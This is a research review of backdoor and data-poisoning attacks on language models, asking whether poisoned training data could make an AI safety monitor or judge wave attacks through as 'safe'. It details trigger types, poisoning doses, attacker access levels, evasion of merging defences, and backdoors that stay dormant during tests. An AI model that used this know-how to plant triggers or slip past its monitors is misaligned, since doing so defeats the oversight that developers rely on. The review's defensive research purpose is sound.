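Several of them, including the German experiment, suggest that the training would remove the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to plant a backdoor that would make models obey harmful requests, but it didn't survive ordinary safety training. A monitor's training is often more intensive, because it drills one distinction over and over, so it might work at least as well. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor at three model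 sizes. However, that backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, and one from pretraining might behave differently.

The gibberish backdoor survived the same kind of later training that had defeated Zhang and colleagues' other backdoor. After that training, models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters still wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The attack had a measurable effect even when the poison was only 0.001% of the pretraining data. The poisoned documents imitated conversations but used none of the finished models' formats, so an attacker may not need to know exactly how a developer will set up a monitor.

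One possible reason that gibberish survived when obedience to harmful requests did not is that safety training is full of harmful requests followed by refusals, but contains nothing that discourages gibberish after a strange phrase. If that is right, a monitor fits neither case neatly. Its training does discourage calling attacks safe. But while training in the German experiment could suppress German altogether, a monitor's training can't suppress the answer "safe", because the monitor must still give it for nearly everything it reads. The training has to break the link between the trigger and the answer, and it probably contains no examples of the trigger.

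Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested something closer to a monitor. They tampered with a small language model called BERT and found that, after it was fine-tuned on clean data as a toxicity filter, it still passed most toxic messages that contained the trigger. The attack worked less well on a spam filter, and they suspect this was because spam is so easy to recognize. If they are right, blatant attacks might be harder to get past a backdoored monitor than subtle ones. Fine-tuning with larger adjustments at each step also weakened some of the backdoors. But their attacker could edit the model's weights directly and prepare them to withstand fine-tuning, so the result is better evidence about the risk from downloaded models than about the risk from poisoned web pages.

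*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent relevant test, used poisoned documents alone. It found that a backdoor survived later clean training in small agents, though it was weakest in the smallest.

These survival tests used much more poison than 250 documents, so the threat to monitors looks less immediate than that figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, so their usual dose of 0.1% was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as 250 documents contain. Even their 0.001% dose was more than twice as much. The 250-document result is about base models, and nobody has shown that a backdoor from so small a dose can survive into a finished monitor.

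The answer matters most when a monitor and the agent it watches come from the same base model, because one set of poisoned documents could then affect both. An attacker who can reach the data used to train the monitor itself has an easier task, because that poison doesn't need to survive another stage of training.

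## The 2026 study of backdoors that make agents act

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to plant, but few attackers would want one. Souly and colleagues suggested that later work study agents that take malicious actions, and Hu and colleagues published an experiment on such agents in 2026. Their backdoor seems much harder to plant than one that produces gibberish, though the two studies differ in too many ways to tell exactly how much harder.

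### One planted command

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using 100 billion tokens for each model in the main experiments. The finished agent turned a user's request into a terminal command. The payload was one fixed command that would download a program from the attacker's address and run it.

The team poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three more stages of training on clean data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 150,000 good answers, nearly half of them about terminal commands or code. Preference training, which aimed at safety, used about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model trained on 200 terminal tasks and got a reward when its command worked.

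To measure the backdoor, the team gave each model about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and had it answer each one 32 times. If the planted command appears in *c*ᵢ of the 32 answers to request *i*, and there are *N* requests, then

Pass@1 = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) ÷ 32*N*

Pass@32 = the share of requests for which *c*ᵢ is at least 1

Pass@1 is the chance of success in one try, and Pass@32 is the chance of at least one success in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That makes sense for an agent installed on thousands of machines. But an attacker facing a monitor usually needs one particular command to get through the first time, so Pass@1 is the better measure for monitors.

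The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name inside a file path, which could turn up in a user's request without any help from the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, these were the results after the last stage of training, averaged over three random seeds:

| Parameters | Rare string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Ordinary string, Pass@32 |
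|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 50.9% | 92.7% |

Models trained without poisoned data never wrote the planted command. The poisoned models almost never wrote it without the trigger, and they did as well as the clean ones on ordinary tests.

Being small protected a model here, although it gave almost no protection against backdoors that produce gibberish. The smallest model wrote the planted command in fewer than 1 in 100 tries, even with the better trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through the later training.

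However, the planted command didn't require much competence, because the model only had to reproduce one memorised line. On a separate test of ordinary terminal tasks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models produced exactly the reference command only 11.5% of the time. That test is strict, since different commands can often do the same job, but the models were clearly not skilled agents. They still wrote the attacker's command in about half of all tries with the ordinary trigger. Another AI model checked a sample of those commands and judged that 98.5% would run as written.

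### Fewer poisoned documents

A dose of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents here, which is a lot for an attacker to slip into training data, so the team repeated the experiment with smaller doses, using one seed for each. The 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string all used 100 billion tokens. In the other runs in this table, each model was trained on about as much text as suits its size, which was 40 billion tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

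| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | rare string | about 500,000 | 3.96% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | rare string | 2,500 | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 2.24% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | rare string | 250 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion | ordinary string | 250 | 0% | 0% |

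The 20.0% in the first row is the best of the three seeds behind the 10.5% average, so the fall from there to 0.8% looks a little steeper than it should. If every try had an independent 3.96% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − 0.9604³², or about 73%. The actual figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor worked fairly often on some requests and never on most.

With 2,500 documents, the planted command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 tries, spread over 14 requests. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably still there, but very weak. With 250 documents, the command appeared in none of the five runs, which covered both triggers on the two smaller models and the ordinary trigger on the largest. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough to make models of every size they tested produce gibberish.

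On a simple count, then, 250 documents bought a working gibberish backdoor, while 2,500 bought a command that appeared once in about 1,400 tries.

### Why the counts don't compare cleanly

The documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. If a model learns from the amount of poisoned text rather than the number of poisoned documents, the run with 2,500 documents might be the right comparison for the gibberish run. Neither study separates the two effects. The command did far worse than gibberish whether the runs are matched by number of documents or by amount of text.

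The results differed even more between triggers. At the same dose and model size, Pass@1 was 1.8% with the rare string and 50.9% with the ordinary one. But the requests also differed. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is plausible. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks such as searching logs, and the team had removed any requests to download or install something. So the gap may depend less on how recognisable each trigger was than on whether the planted command resembled a reasonable answer.

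Souly and colleagues also measured gibberish in models fresh from pretraining, while Hu and colleagues' main figures come after three more stages of training. The backdoor appeared more often after those stages. In the 4-billion-parameter models, the rare string's Pass@32 was 0.4% after pretraining, 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% at the end. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't learned to answer requests in the agent's format, so the backdoor has little chance to appear until fine-tuning teaches that format. Comparing the two payloads straight after pretraining would therefore make the command look harder to implant than it is.

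The measures also differ. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas Hu and colleagues required one specific command with the right address.

The low-dose results each come from a single seed, and results varied widely between seeds. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger and the full 0.1% dose, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. This variation probably explains why 2,500 poisoned documents appeared to work better than 50,000. It may also explain why 50,000 gave 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the larger one, though the smaller model had also read less clean text to dilute them. If dilution caused the difference, the rule that only the number of poisoned documents matters would fail for this payload, but one run of each kind isn't enough to tell.

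### A closer comparison

The gibberish experiments of Zhang and colleagues are a better match because they used the same amount of text, the same 0.1% dose and the same first two stages of later training. After those stages, their models still wrote gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models wrote the planted command in 2.3% of tries with the rare string.

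Those models had learned from a new kind of poisoned text. When Hu and colleagues used text modelled on Zhang and colleagues', Pass@1 was 0.0%. The architecture and the later training data still differed, but the dose, the amount of text, the kind of poison and the order of the stages were much the same. This is fairly good evidence, independent of the single-seed runs, that the command was harder to plant than gibberish.

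The reason it was harder is less clear. The command had to be exact, but exactness alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since another of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors made the model repeat the user's prompt word for word and also survived the later training. Competition from other learned responses may matter more. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning contained tens of thousands of terminal requests with proper answers, so when a model was asked to search a log, the planted command had to displace a well-practised response, while gibberish had no comparable response to displace.

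### From a simple payload to a complex one

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses a scenario in which many AI agents carry the same dormant rule and a common signal sets it off. Matsuoka calls it "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns secretly conditioned soldiers against their leaders. He accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible. But he argues that it doesn't prove that 250 documents could plant a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model, because the payload was gibberish and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

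Hu and colleagues' results support him. 250 documents were not enough to plant even one memorised command, and they say they haven't shown that an attacker could durably plant commands that adapt to the computer the agent is running on. Complex policies are possible when the attacker controls the fine-tuning. Matsuoka describes an experiment called Back-Reveal, in which a trigger made agents look up private information in their memory and send it out. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, but the researchers used 2,500 training samples for each of 50 triggers in every subject area they tested. That is far more than 250 web pages, though fewer samples might have been enough.

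The objection is weaker when the payload is a monitor's wrong verdict. According to Matsuoka, a data theft needs access to a secret, an active trigger, the authority to act, a route out and somebody to receive the data. A backdoored agent has to find the secret and send it without spoiling the attempt. If the backdoor is in the monitor, the attacking agent does all of that, and the monitor only has to give a one-bit answer. That answer is simpler than the planted command and, unlike gibberish, is something the monitor already produces in its normal work. We therefore can't infer much about how hard this payload is to plant from evidence that complex ones are hard to plant.

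There is also a little direct evidence that poisoned text can plant wrong answers to simple choices. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned text, again 0.1% of the training data, favoured one brand of printer over another or said that the shorter of two rivers was the longer. The preference persisted through later training, but it had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor.

But a verdict that is simple to give can still be hard to plant. A monitor reading an attack already tends to flag it, much as the agent already had a proper answer for the log search, and the trigger must overcome that tendency. Hu and colleagues' rare string usually failed to do so, and the one-word verdicts that Hughes and colleagues planted were also unreliable in some models. A planted "safe" may behave like the gibberish, because the answer is so easy, or like the planted command, because the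 competing answer is so strong.

The difference would matter a great deal to the company in the worked example, whose monitor misses 5% of attacks anyway. If the trigger worked as often as the rare string did in the 4-billion-parameter agents, 1.8% of the time, a triggered attack would pass with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.018 ≈ 6.7%

which is hardly worth an attacker's trouble. At the ordinary string's 50.9%, the figure would be about 53%.

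Under Matsuoka's rule, evidence for each part of an attack does not count as evidence for the whole. The small dose, the survival through later training and the wrong one-word verdict have so far appeared only in separate experiments. It is reasonable to infer that a monitor's backdoor would be easier to implant than an agent's. Testing this would require training two copies of the same base model with the same trigger and dose, one as an agent and one as a monitor, and comparing how often each payload appears.

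## Judge models trained on poisoned scores

Judge models, which grade other models' answers, offer the closest well-studied test of whether a backdoor can make a monitor label an attack "safe" after it has been well trained to label such attacks "unsafe". Developers use judges to compare models, check the quality of text and code, and supply the grades that some kinds of training need, because paying people to read so many answers would be slow and expensive.

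*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges by how many answers they read at once. A pointwise judge scores a single answer, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. A monitor is much like a pointwise judge because it reads one item and returns a score. The survey also includes checking the actions of AI agents among the jobs judges do. Judges' grades and monitors' suspicion scores run in opposite directions, so a planted high grade in a judge corresponds to a planted low suspicion score in a monitor.

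A leaderboard averages a judge's grades over many answers, so someone cheating needs the judge to be wrong repeatedly, whereas one wrong score from a monitor may be enough to let an attack through.

### Top marks for bad answers

Only one of the 45 studies in the survey planted a backdoor in a judge. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B to write feedback on an answer and then grade it from 1 to 5. They imagined an adversary who wants the judge to give the adversary's model good grades. That model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and its answers always carried the trigger. It answered 80 questions, and the attack success rate was the share of its answers that got a 5.

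The answers were poor. Without the backdoor, the judge gave them an average score of 1.5, and GPT-4o-mini, the team's reference model from OpenAI, gave them about 1.6. The team then poisoned 10% of the judge's training data, using a rare word as the trigger and the fullest access to the data. The judge's average rose to 4.9, and 75 of the 80 answers got a 5.

This judge graded ordinary answers poorly, giving the same grade as GPT-4o-mini only 42.5% of the time before the poisoning and 45% afterwards. It still responded to the trigger 94% of the time, and anyone who checked its ordinary grades would have seen no decline.

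The planted grade had to replace one the judge had learned to give, just as the planted command had to replace a learned one in Hu and colleagues' agents, but it did so far more often. One likely reason is that Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in the last stage of training, whereas Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining text and then ran three stages of clean training. *BadJudge* is therefore good evidence that a small model can hold this kind of payload, but much weaker evidence that poisoned web pages could plant it.

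Because the judge writes feedback before it grades, a check might catch it giving a 5 after a list of complaints. The team had a 70-billion-parameter model look for such contradictions, but the worked examples in the published prompt have their answers reversed, with consistent judgements marked as contradictory. The model flagged 26% of the judgements with the rare-word trigger and 77.5% of those without any trigger. The check failed if the model followed the instruction, but if it followed the examples, it caught about 74% of the triggered judgements and raised false alarms on 22.5% of the others. The result is too ambiguous to settle whether written explanations would expose a backdoored monitor.

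### Three levels of access

Tong and colleagues classify attackers by what they control in the judge's training data. Someone who posts web pages controls the text of some examples, but not their scores or which pages the developer collects. A dishonest annotator, who writes or grades examples, controls both text and scores but can't choose freely which examples to poison. An attacker with full access, such as a supplier of poisoned weights or a saboteur inside the company, controls the text, the scores and the choice of examples. Tong and colleagues concede that most such cases are extreme.

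They tried three triggers at each level: a rare word, a biblical writing style and an unusual sentence structure. The last column of the table shows how often the poisoned judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers. Before the poisoning, it agreed 42.5% of the time.

| Access | Trigger | Average score, before and after | Share of 5s, before and after | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
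| Web pages | rare word | 1.31, 2.33 | 0%, 1.3% | 55.0% |
| Web pages | style | 1.55, 1.24 | 0%, 0% | 47.5% |
| Web pages | sentence structure | 1.39, 1.34 | 0%, 0% | 51.2% |
| Annotator | rare word | 1.35, 2.96 | 0%, 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Annotator | style | 2.38, 4.62 | 13.8%, 85.0% | 23.8% |
| Annotator | sentence structure | 1.38, 1.70 | 0%, 10.0% | 43.8% |
| Full | rare word | 1.51, 4.90 | 0%, 93.8% | 45.0% |
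| Full | style | 1.77, 4.00 | 5.0%, 62.5% | 33.8% |
| Full | sentence structure | 1.77, 4.71 | 5.0%, 87.5% | 25.0% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack grows more severe as the attacker's access increases. This holds for the rare-word and sentence-structure triggers, but the style trigger worked better for the annotator than for the attacker with full access. With 80 answers per run, some of that difference could be luck. They describe the main results as averages over three random seeds, but every percentage is a multiple of 1.25 points (allowing for rounding), as one would expect from a single run on 80 answers.

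The abstract of *BadJudge* reports "a 20% score inflation" from web poisoning. This seems to be the one-point gain, on a five-point scale, from the rare-word trigger. That gain is 78% of the original score. But the other two triggers did not raise scores at this level of poisoning, and even with the rare word, only one of 80 answers received a 5.

For a monitor, the share of scores that cross the threshold matters more than the average. If 80 answers average 2.33 and only one scores 5, anywhere from 1 to 35 of them could have scored 4 or more. A monitor with a threshold of 4 might therefore be almost unaffected or badly compromised.

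Suppose that a 5 from the judge corresponds to a "safe" verdict from the monitor in the worked example, which misses 5% of attacks anyway. With the rare word, the chance that a triggered attack passes would be

web pages: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0125 ≈ 6%

annotator: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 29%

full access: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9375 ≈ 94%

On these figures, the outsider gains very little, and the people who label the developer's data and the company that supplies its model are much greater threats. A real outsider may gain even less, because Tong and colleagues simulated web poisoning by placing the poison in the judge's own fine-tuning data, whereas poison from real web pages would usually have to survive later training.

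### Rare words, style and sentence structure

With full access, all three triggers raised the judge's average score to 4 or more. The rare word was the most reliable and did the least damage to the judge's ordinary work, but a meaningless word in the middle of an answer is easy to see. Style and sentence structure are harder to notice in the text, though biblical prose would be conspicuous in a coding agent's commands. These two triggers did more damage to the judge's ordinary work, which left more evidence of the attack. After an annotator's attack with the style trigger, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 42.5% to 23.8%.

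Tong and colleagues suggest that the judge confused the planted sentence structure with other grammatical features it had learned to grade. If so, a subtle trigger could make the judge score clean inputs badly, and a tester might notice the decline without guessing the trigger. The company in the worked example could not rely on this, because the attacker could use a rare word as the trigger instead.

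The results differed for a pairwise judge, which compared answers from the adversary's model with answers from Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. With full access, the rare word raised the adversary's win rate from 22.5% to 95%. The other two triggers lowered it, from 21.2% to 10% with the style trigger and to 6.25% with the sentence structure. One possible reason is that a pairwise judge must also work out which answer contains the trigger, and this may be easier for a single word than for a pattern spread over a whole text. A monitor usually rates one item at a time, so the pointwise results are probably a better guide to how it would behave.

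The backdoor can also lower scores. In another experiment, the trigger appeared in a competitor's answers. Before the poisoning, the judge already gave the lowest grade to between 64% and 81% of these answers. When the attacker had at least an annotator's access, the poisoned judge gave it to between 95% and 100% of them, so the poisoning accounts for only part of that high rate. In a monitor, the equivalent backdoor would let an attacker trigger false alarms.

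### Other judges and smaller doses

With a rare word as the trigger and full access, the attack had similar success on two other pointwise judges, working 90% of the time on Qwen 1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 79% on Llama 3 with 8 billion. The same kind of trigger worked on BERT, which Kurita and colleagues also attacked, when it ranked search results as a listwise judge. The poisoned passage came first in 96.9% of 6,980 searches, compared with 0.7% for a clean passage. Tong and colleagues' results table shows that poisoning 10% of the training data for a safety filter with 1 billion parameters raised the share of unsafe prompts it passed from 45% to 82.9%, although their abstract puts the second figure at 89%.

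*BadJudge* also tested poisoning only 1% of the Mistral judge's data, again with a rare word as the trigger and full access. In the main text, the adversary's average score more than triples, from 1.4 to 4.6. The detailed results in the appendix show a smaller rise, from 2.03 to 4.54, with 76% of the answers scored 5. They also show the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini falling from 45% to 22.5%, although the main text mentions only a marginal drop. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore worked, but the attack may be easier to notice than the main text suggests.

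One per cent of this dataset is about 1,000 examples, more than ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. Tong and colleagues didn't test a smaller number, so their study doesn't establish a minimum. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that the same small number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, whatever the size of the training set.

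### Averaging the weights

The defence that worked best for the pointwise judge was model merging, which averages the weights of separately trained models. Tong and colleagues trained a pointwise judge and a pairwise judge from the same base model, poisoned both, and averaged their weights. Developers already merge judges to get one model that does both jobs, so the defence requires almost nothing extra. Merging also doesn't filter out any answers. Tong and colleagues point out that a defence that filters out suspicious answers will sometimes reject honest ones, which makes the judge unfair.

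With the rare word and full access, merging cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 0% and the average score from 4.9 to 1.62. The 0% comes from 80 answers, so by the rule of three the true rate is probably below about 4%. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data did nearly as well, with an attack success rate of 6.25%, but it needs data the developer knows is clean.

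It may seem odd that averaging two poisoned models should produce a healthy one. If *W* stands for the base model's weights, and *A* and *B* for the changes that training made in each judge, then

merged weights = ½(*W* + *A*) + ½(*W* + *B*) = *W* + ½*A* + ½*B*

Averaging halves a change that appears only in *A*, and half of a backdoor may be too weak to alter a grade. A change that appears in both *A* and *B* keeps its full strength, because the two halves add up. General skill at judging is likely to be in both, but the two backdoors may have had less in common because their payloads differed, with a grade of 5 in one judge and a preference in the other.

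Merging worked much less well on the pairwise task, where the judge still chose the adversary's answer 58.8% of the time. That was down from 95%, but the rate had been 22.5% before any poisoning. The abstract's claim that merging reduces the attack success rate to nearly zero is true only of the pointwise task.

Earlier work also suggests that merging only two models is not enough. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch* and tested it mainly on small text classifiers. One of their BERT models classified film reviews as positive or negative and was backdoored to call any review containing certain rare words negative. Merging it with one clean model reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 59.3%. Merging it with four other backdoored models, each with a different kind of trigger, reduced the rate to 17.3%, and adding a clean model to those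 five reduced it to 12.7%. A clean model mislabels 8.6% of these reviews as negative anyway, so little of the backdoor's effect remained. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

The formula helps explain why four poisoned partners helped more than one clean one. In an average of *n* models, a change in only one of them shrinks to 1/*n* of its size, so each of the five backdoors kept a fifth of its strength, compared with half with a single partner. This works only if the backdoors differ. If one attacker had planted the same backdoor in all five models, the average would probably have kept it.

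Tong and colleagues did not test their defence against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows about the defence and prepares for it. Others have tested merging against such attackers, but with general language models rather than judges. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports a backdoor that merged models inherited across several merging methods and tasks. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor designed with merging in mind worked 91.67% of the time when two models were averaged and never when seven were. The researchers had not tuned that attack for large merges, so averaging seven models is not guaranteed to be safe. A developer who expects a determined attacker should not rely on averaging only two models, the number Tong and colleagues used.

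Merging has another limit, which adding more models would not remove. The models must share a base, and the formula carries the base weights *W* into the result in full. If the pretraining data was poisoned, every model built on that base starts with the same backdoor. Averaging seven of them would probably leave it intact, except where their later training had already weakened it.

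## Which triggers a weak model can recognise

Tong and colleagues' judge responded more reliably to a rare word than to a style of writing. If weaker models are even worse at recognising subtle triggers, a developer might hope that a weak monitor could be backdoored only with crude ones, which people are more likely to spot. Whether that is reasonable depends on what makes a trigger subtle.

### Three kinds of difficulty

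People may call a trigger complex because it is hard for a person to notice, hard for a model to learn from examples, or hard to compute even for someone who knows the rule. A trigger can have any one of these properties without the others.

A backdoored monitor could use text length as its trigger, for example by passing everything longer than 2,000 tokens. A person reading one of those items would see nothing odd in it, and the rule is simple enough for a small model to learn easily.

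Suppose the trigger is any chess position from which White can force mate in six moves. Anyone can see that the text contains a chess position, but checking whether White can force mate takes a long search. A small model that has to answer without writing out any working would almost certainly fail to tell which positions qualify.

A trigger can be easy to check but hard to learn. Suppose the attacker has a secret list of 30 words, each of which appears in about half of all texts, independently of the others. The trigger is present when a text contains an odd number of them. Someone with the list can check a text in a minute, but a model that has worked out 29 of the words still does no better than chance, because the last word reverses the answer about half the time. Training improves a model in small steps that each make it slightly more accurate, and here learning only some of the words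 doesn't improve accuracy.

A weak model is worse than a strong one at recognising triggers that are hard to compute, and perhaps also those that are hard to learn. How easily a person would notice a trigger doesn't directly affect whether the model can recognise it, so a weak monitor can have a backdoor whose trigger no reader would spot.

### Recognition without planning

The tests behind capability-based trust check for planning, among other things. To plan, a model has to work out a series of steps that depend on one another, and one bad step can ruin the rest. It can recognise a trigger without planning, because it only has to give one answer about one text. Spam filters, which can't plan, have classified text this way for decades.

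A useful monitor can't be very bad at recognition. It has to distinguish a command that clears a temporary folder from one that deletes a live database, and the two may differ by only a few characters. A developer who picks the small model that is best at noticing such differences also gets one that is good at noticing triggers.

Sometimes a model already has the information that a trigger depends on. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted triggers based on length in models that sorted news articles by topic. They tested whether they could tell long articles from short ones using the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model, one layer at a time. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen long article scores higher than a randomly chosen short one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a model without a backdoor, length was easy to read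 from the early layers, but the AUC fell to 0.90 by the last layer. In the backdoored model, it stayed at 1.0 throughout. Both models had information about length because a language model has to keep track of word order. The poisoned training preserved that information and connected it to an answer.

### A fixed phrase

The easiest trigger to recognise is a fixed phrase, because the model only has to detect tokens it has seen before. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small open model answers questions about capital cities, and users often suggest an answer in the question. The model normally ignores the suggestion and is right about 88% of the time. When a short, meaningless phrase comes before the question, it agrees with the user even if the suggestion is wrong, such as Quito for the capital of Peru.

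Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a fixed trigger phrase in a model much closer to a monitor. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and labelled messages "injection" or "benign". (A prompt injection is text that tries to make an AI system follow an outsider's instructions.) Without the trigger, the clean and backdoored versions each missed five of the 60 injections in the test set. With the trigger, the backdoored version missed all 60.

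The clean version missed only one of the 60 when the phrase was present, so the phrase seems to have made it slightly more suspicious. The poisoning therefore completely overrode a strong tendency to give the opposite answer, as it would have to do to make a monitor answer "safe". But Lelle, like Tong and colleagues, added the poison in the last stage of training, so the result is weak evidence about poisoned web pages.

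*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes useful applications of the same mechanism. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to change their behaviour when a marker appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's text. Depending on the marker, the model refused harmful requests, opened with a fixed polite sentence, identified itself by a set name or unlocked a restricted kind of medical answer. The marker worked every time in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The lowest rate was 82%, for the restricted answers on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Without the marker, the behaviour appeared at most 4% of the time.

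Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, needed only 10 to 20 examples of each marker. They could also learn all four markers at once with little interference, whereas Gemma became much less reliable at unlocking restricted answers when it also had to learn the other three markers. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of marked and ordinary examples, which a poisoner could seldom arrange, though Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of marked examples matters more than their proportion. Li and colleagues tested no models smaller than 7 billion parameters.

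Markers of five tokens worked at high rates, and extending them to 30 changed the results only slightly, except on Gemma, where the shortest markers were less reliable on the hardest task. This helps an attacker, because a longer trigger is much harder to guess but about as easy for the model to learn. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible five-token sequences.

That calculation assumes the model responds only to the whole sequence. If one token is enough to trigger the backdoor, a tester has at most 100,000 possibilities to try, which is feasible.

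### Combinations of words

A model may well respond to only part of a trigger. Lelle's trigger was a citation of a particular section of a numbered technical standard. The model passed 96% of injections that came with any reference to the same series of standards, but only 17% of those with a similar citation from another series. It had learned to respond to one distinctive abbreviation rather than to the exact citation or the general look of a citation.

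A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned a different shortcut from the same examples. It responded to the common word at the start of the phrase, passing 90% of injections that began with that word and 5% of those that didn't. A backdoor this broad is riskier for the attacker because ordinary messages could trigger it and a tester could find it by accident.

Lelle also tried a trigger made of common words, about twice as long as the citation. With the same number of poisoned examples, it worked 79% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the citation. In this case the 1.5-billion-parameter model did rely on several words together, which made the trigger harder to learn but not hard enough to prevent an attack.

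A stricter kind of combination has two separate conditions, and the model must respond only when both hold. Wen and colleagues combined a rare word with a minimum length. Let *x* be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and let *y* be 1 if the text is long enough and 0 if not. The trigger is present when

*x* + *y* > 1.5

A single artificial neuron can check that a text both contains the word and is long enough, but learning to do this was harder. At first the model responded to the word even in some texts that were too short, because the word was a much clearer signal than the length. This happened even though the training data included texts that met only one condition, all with the normal answer. The model learned to require both conditions only after the team changed the mix of examples.

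### Style, language and length

No single token identifies a style or grammatical pattern, so the model has to combine weak evidence from the whole text, such as word order, sentence length and vocabulary. Language models do this constantly because it helps them predict the next word. Tong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge responded to a biblical style and to an unusual sentence structure, though its ordinary grading got somewhat worse.

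The language of a text should be easier to recognise, since almost every word is evidence of it. *BadLingual* (2025) used language as the trigger and found that too much training could weaken the backdoor. The model came to rely on particular features of the poisoned examples, so the trigger carried over less well to other tasks. This may have begun before 500 training steps for French, but only after 2,000 for German and Italian. As with the citations, the model could fit the poisoned examples without learning the rule the attacker intended.

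Length is also a property of the whole text. Wen and colleagues tested three length triggers: a minimum length, a range of lengths and one exact length. On four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, all three worked at least 96% of the time. However, the models hadn't learned a sharp rule, because texts a token or so away from the exact length sometimes set off the backdoor too.

The exact-length trigger was also the easiest to disrupt. Its attack success rate fell from 97% to 78% when the number of ordinary training examples with the trigger length and the correct answer rose from 20 to 100. For the minimum-length trigger, the rate fell only from 98% to 95%. This supports the earlier explanation that clean text does little to dilute poison unless it contains the trigger.

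A length trigger can also go off without an attacker. In simulated chatbot conversations, the planted behaviour appeared 1% of the time in those under 500 tokens and 78% of the time in those over 700. A monitor that rereads the whole session at every step could cross such a threshold too. It would then miss more attacks in long sessions, and people would probably blame the ordinary difficulty of reading long records. But a developer who thought to test the same attacks in short and long sessions could find the change without guessing any trigger words.

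### Topics, situations and tests

To respond to a topic, a model has to recognise that texts with few words in common are about the same thing. Models do this routinely, and the clean 4-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues used as a baseline sorted news articles into four topics with 92% accuracy. A model that can label a topic can probably also learn to give a planted answer when that topic appears. This is an inference, because none of the experiments described so far measured how well a topic works as a trigger in a small model.

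A situation is harder to recognise because the model has to combine several facts. For example, it might have to notice that the agent is working on a bank's systems, has just received new access rights and is acting without a person's approval. Anthropic's monitor, which people use on real work, often misjudged what a user had consented to, which also requires judging a situation. A much weaker monitor would presumably make more of these mistakes, so a backdoor triggered by a situation would be unreliable.

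The hardest judgement of this sort is whether the setting is real or a test. A backdoor that stayed inactive in every test would be very useful to an attacker. Making this judgement properly would require knowledge of how developers build tests and the ability to recognise when a session looks staged. These are part of the situational awareness that capability tests measure, and a weak model should fail those tests.

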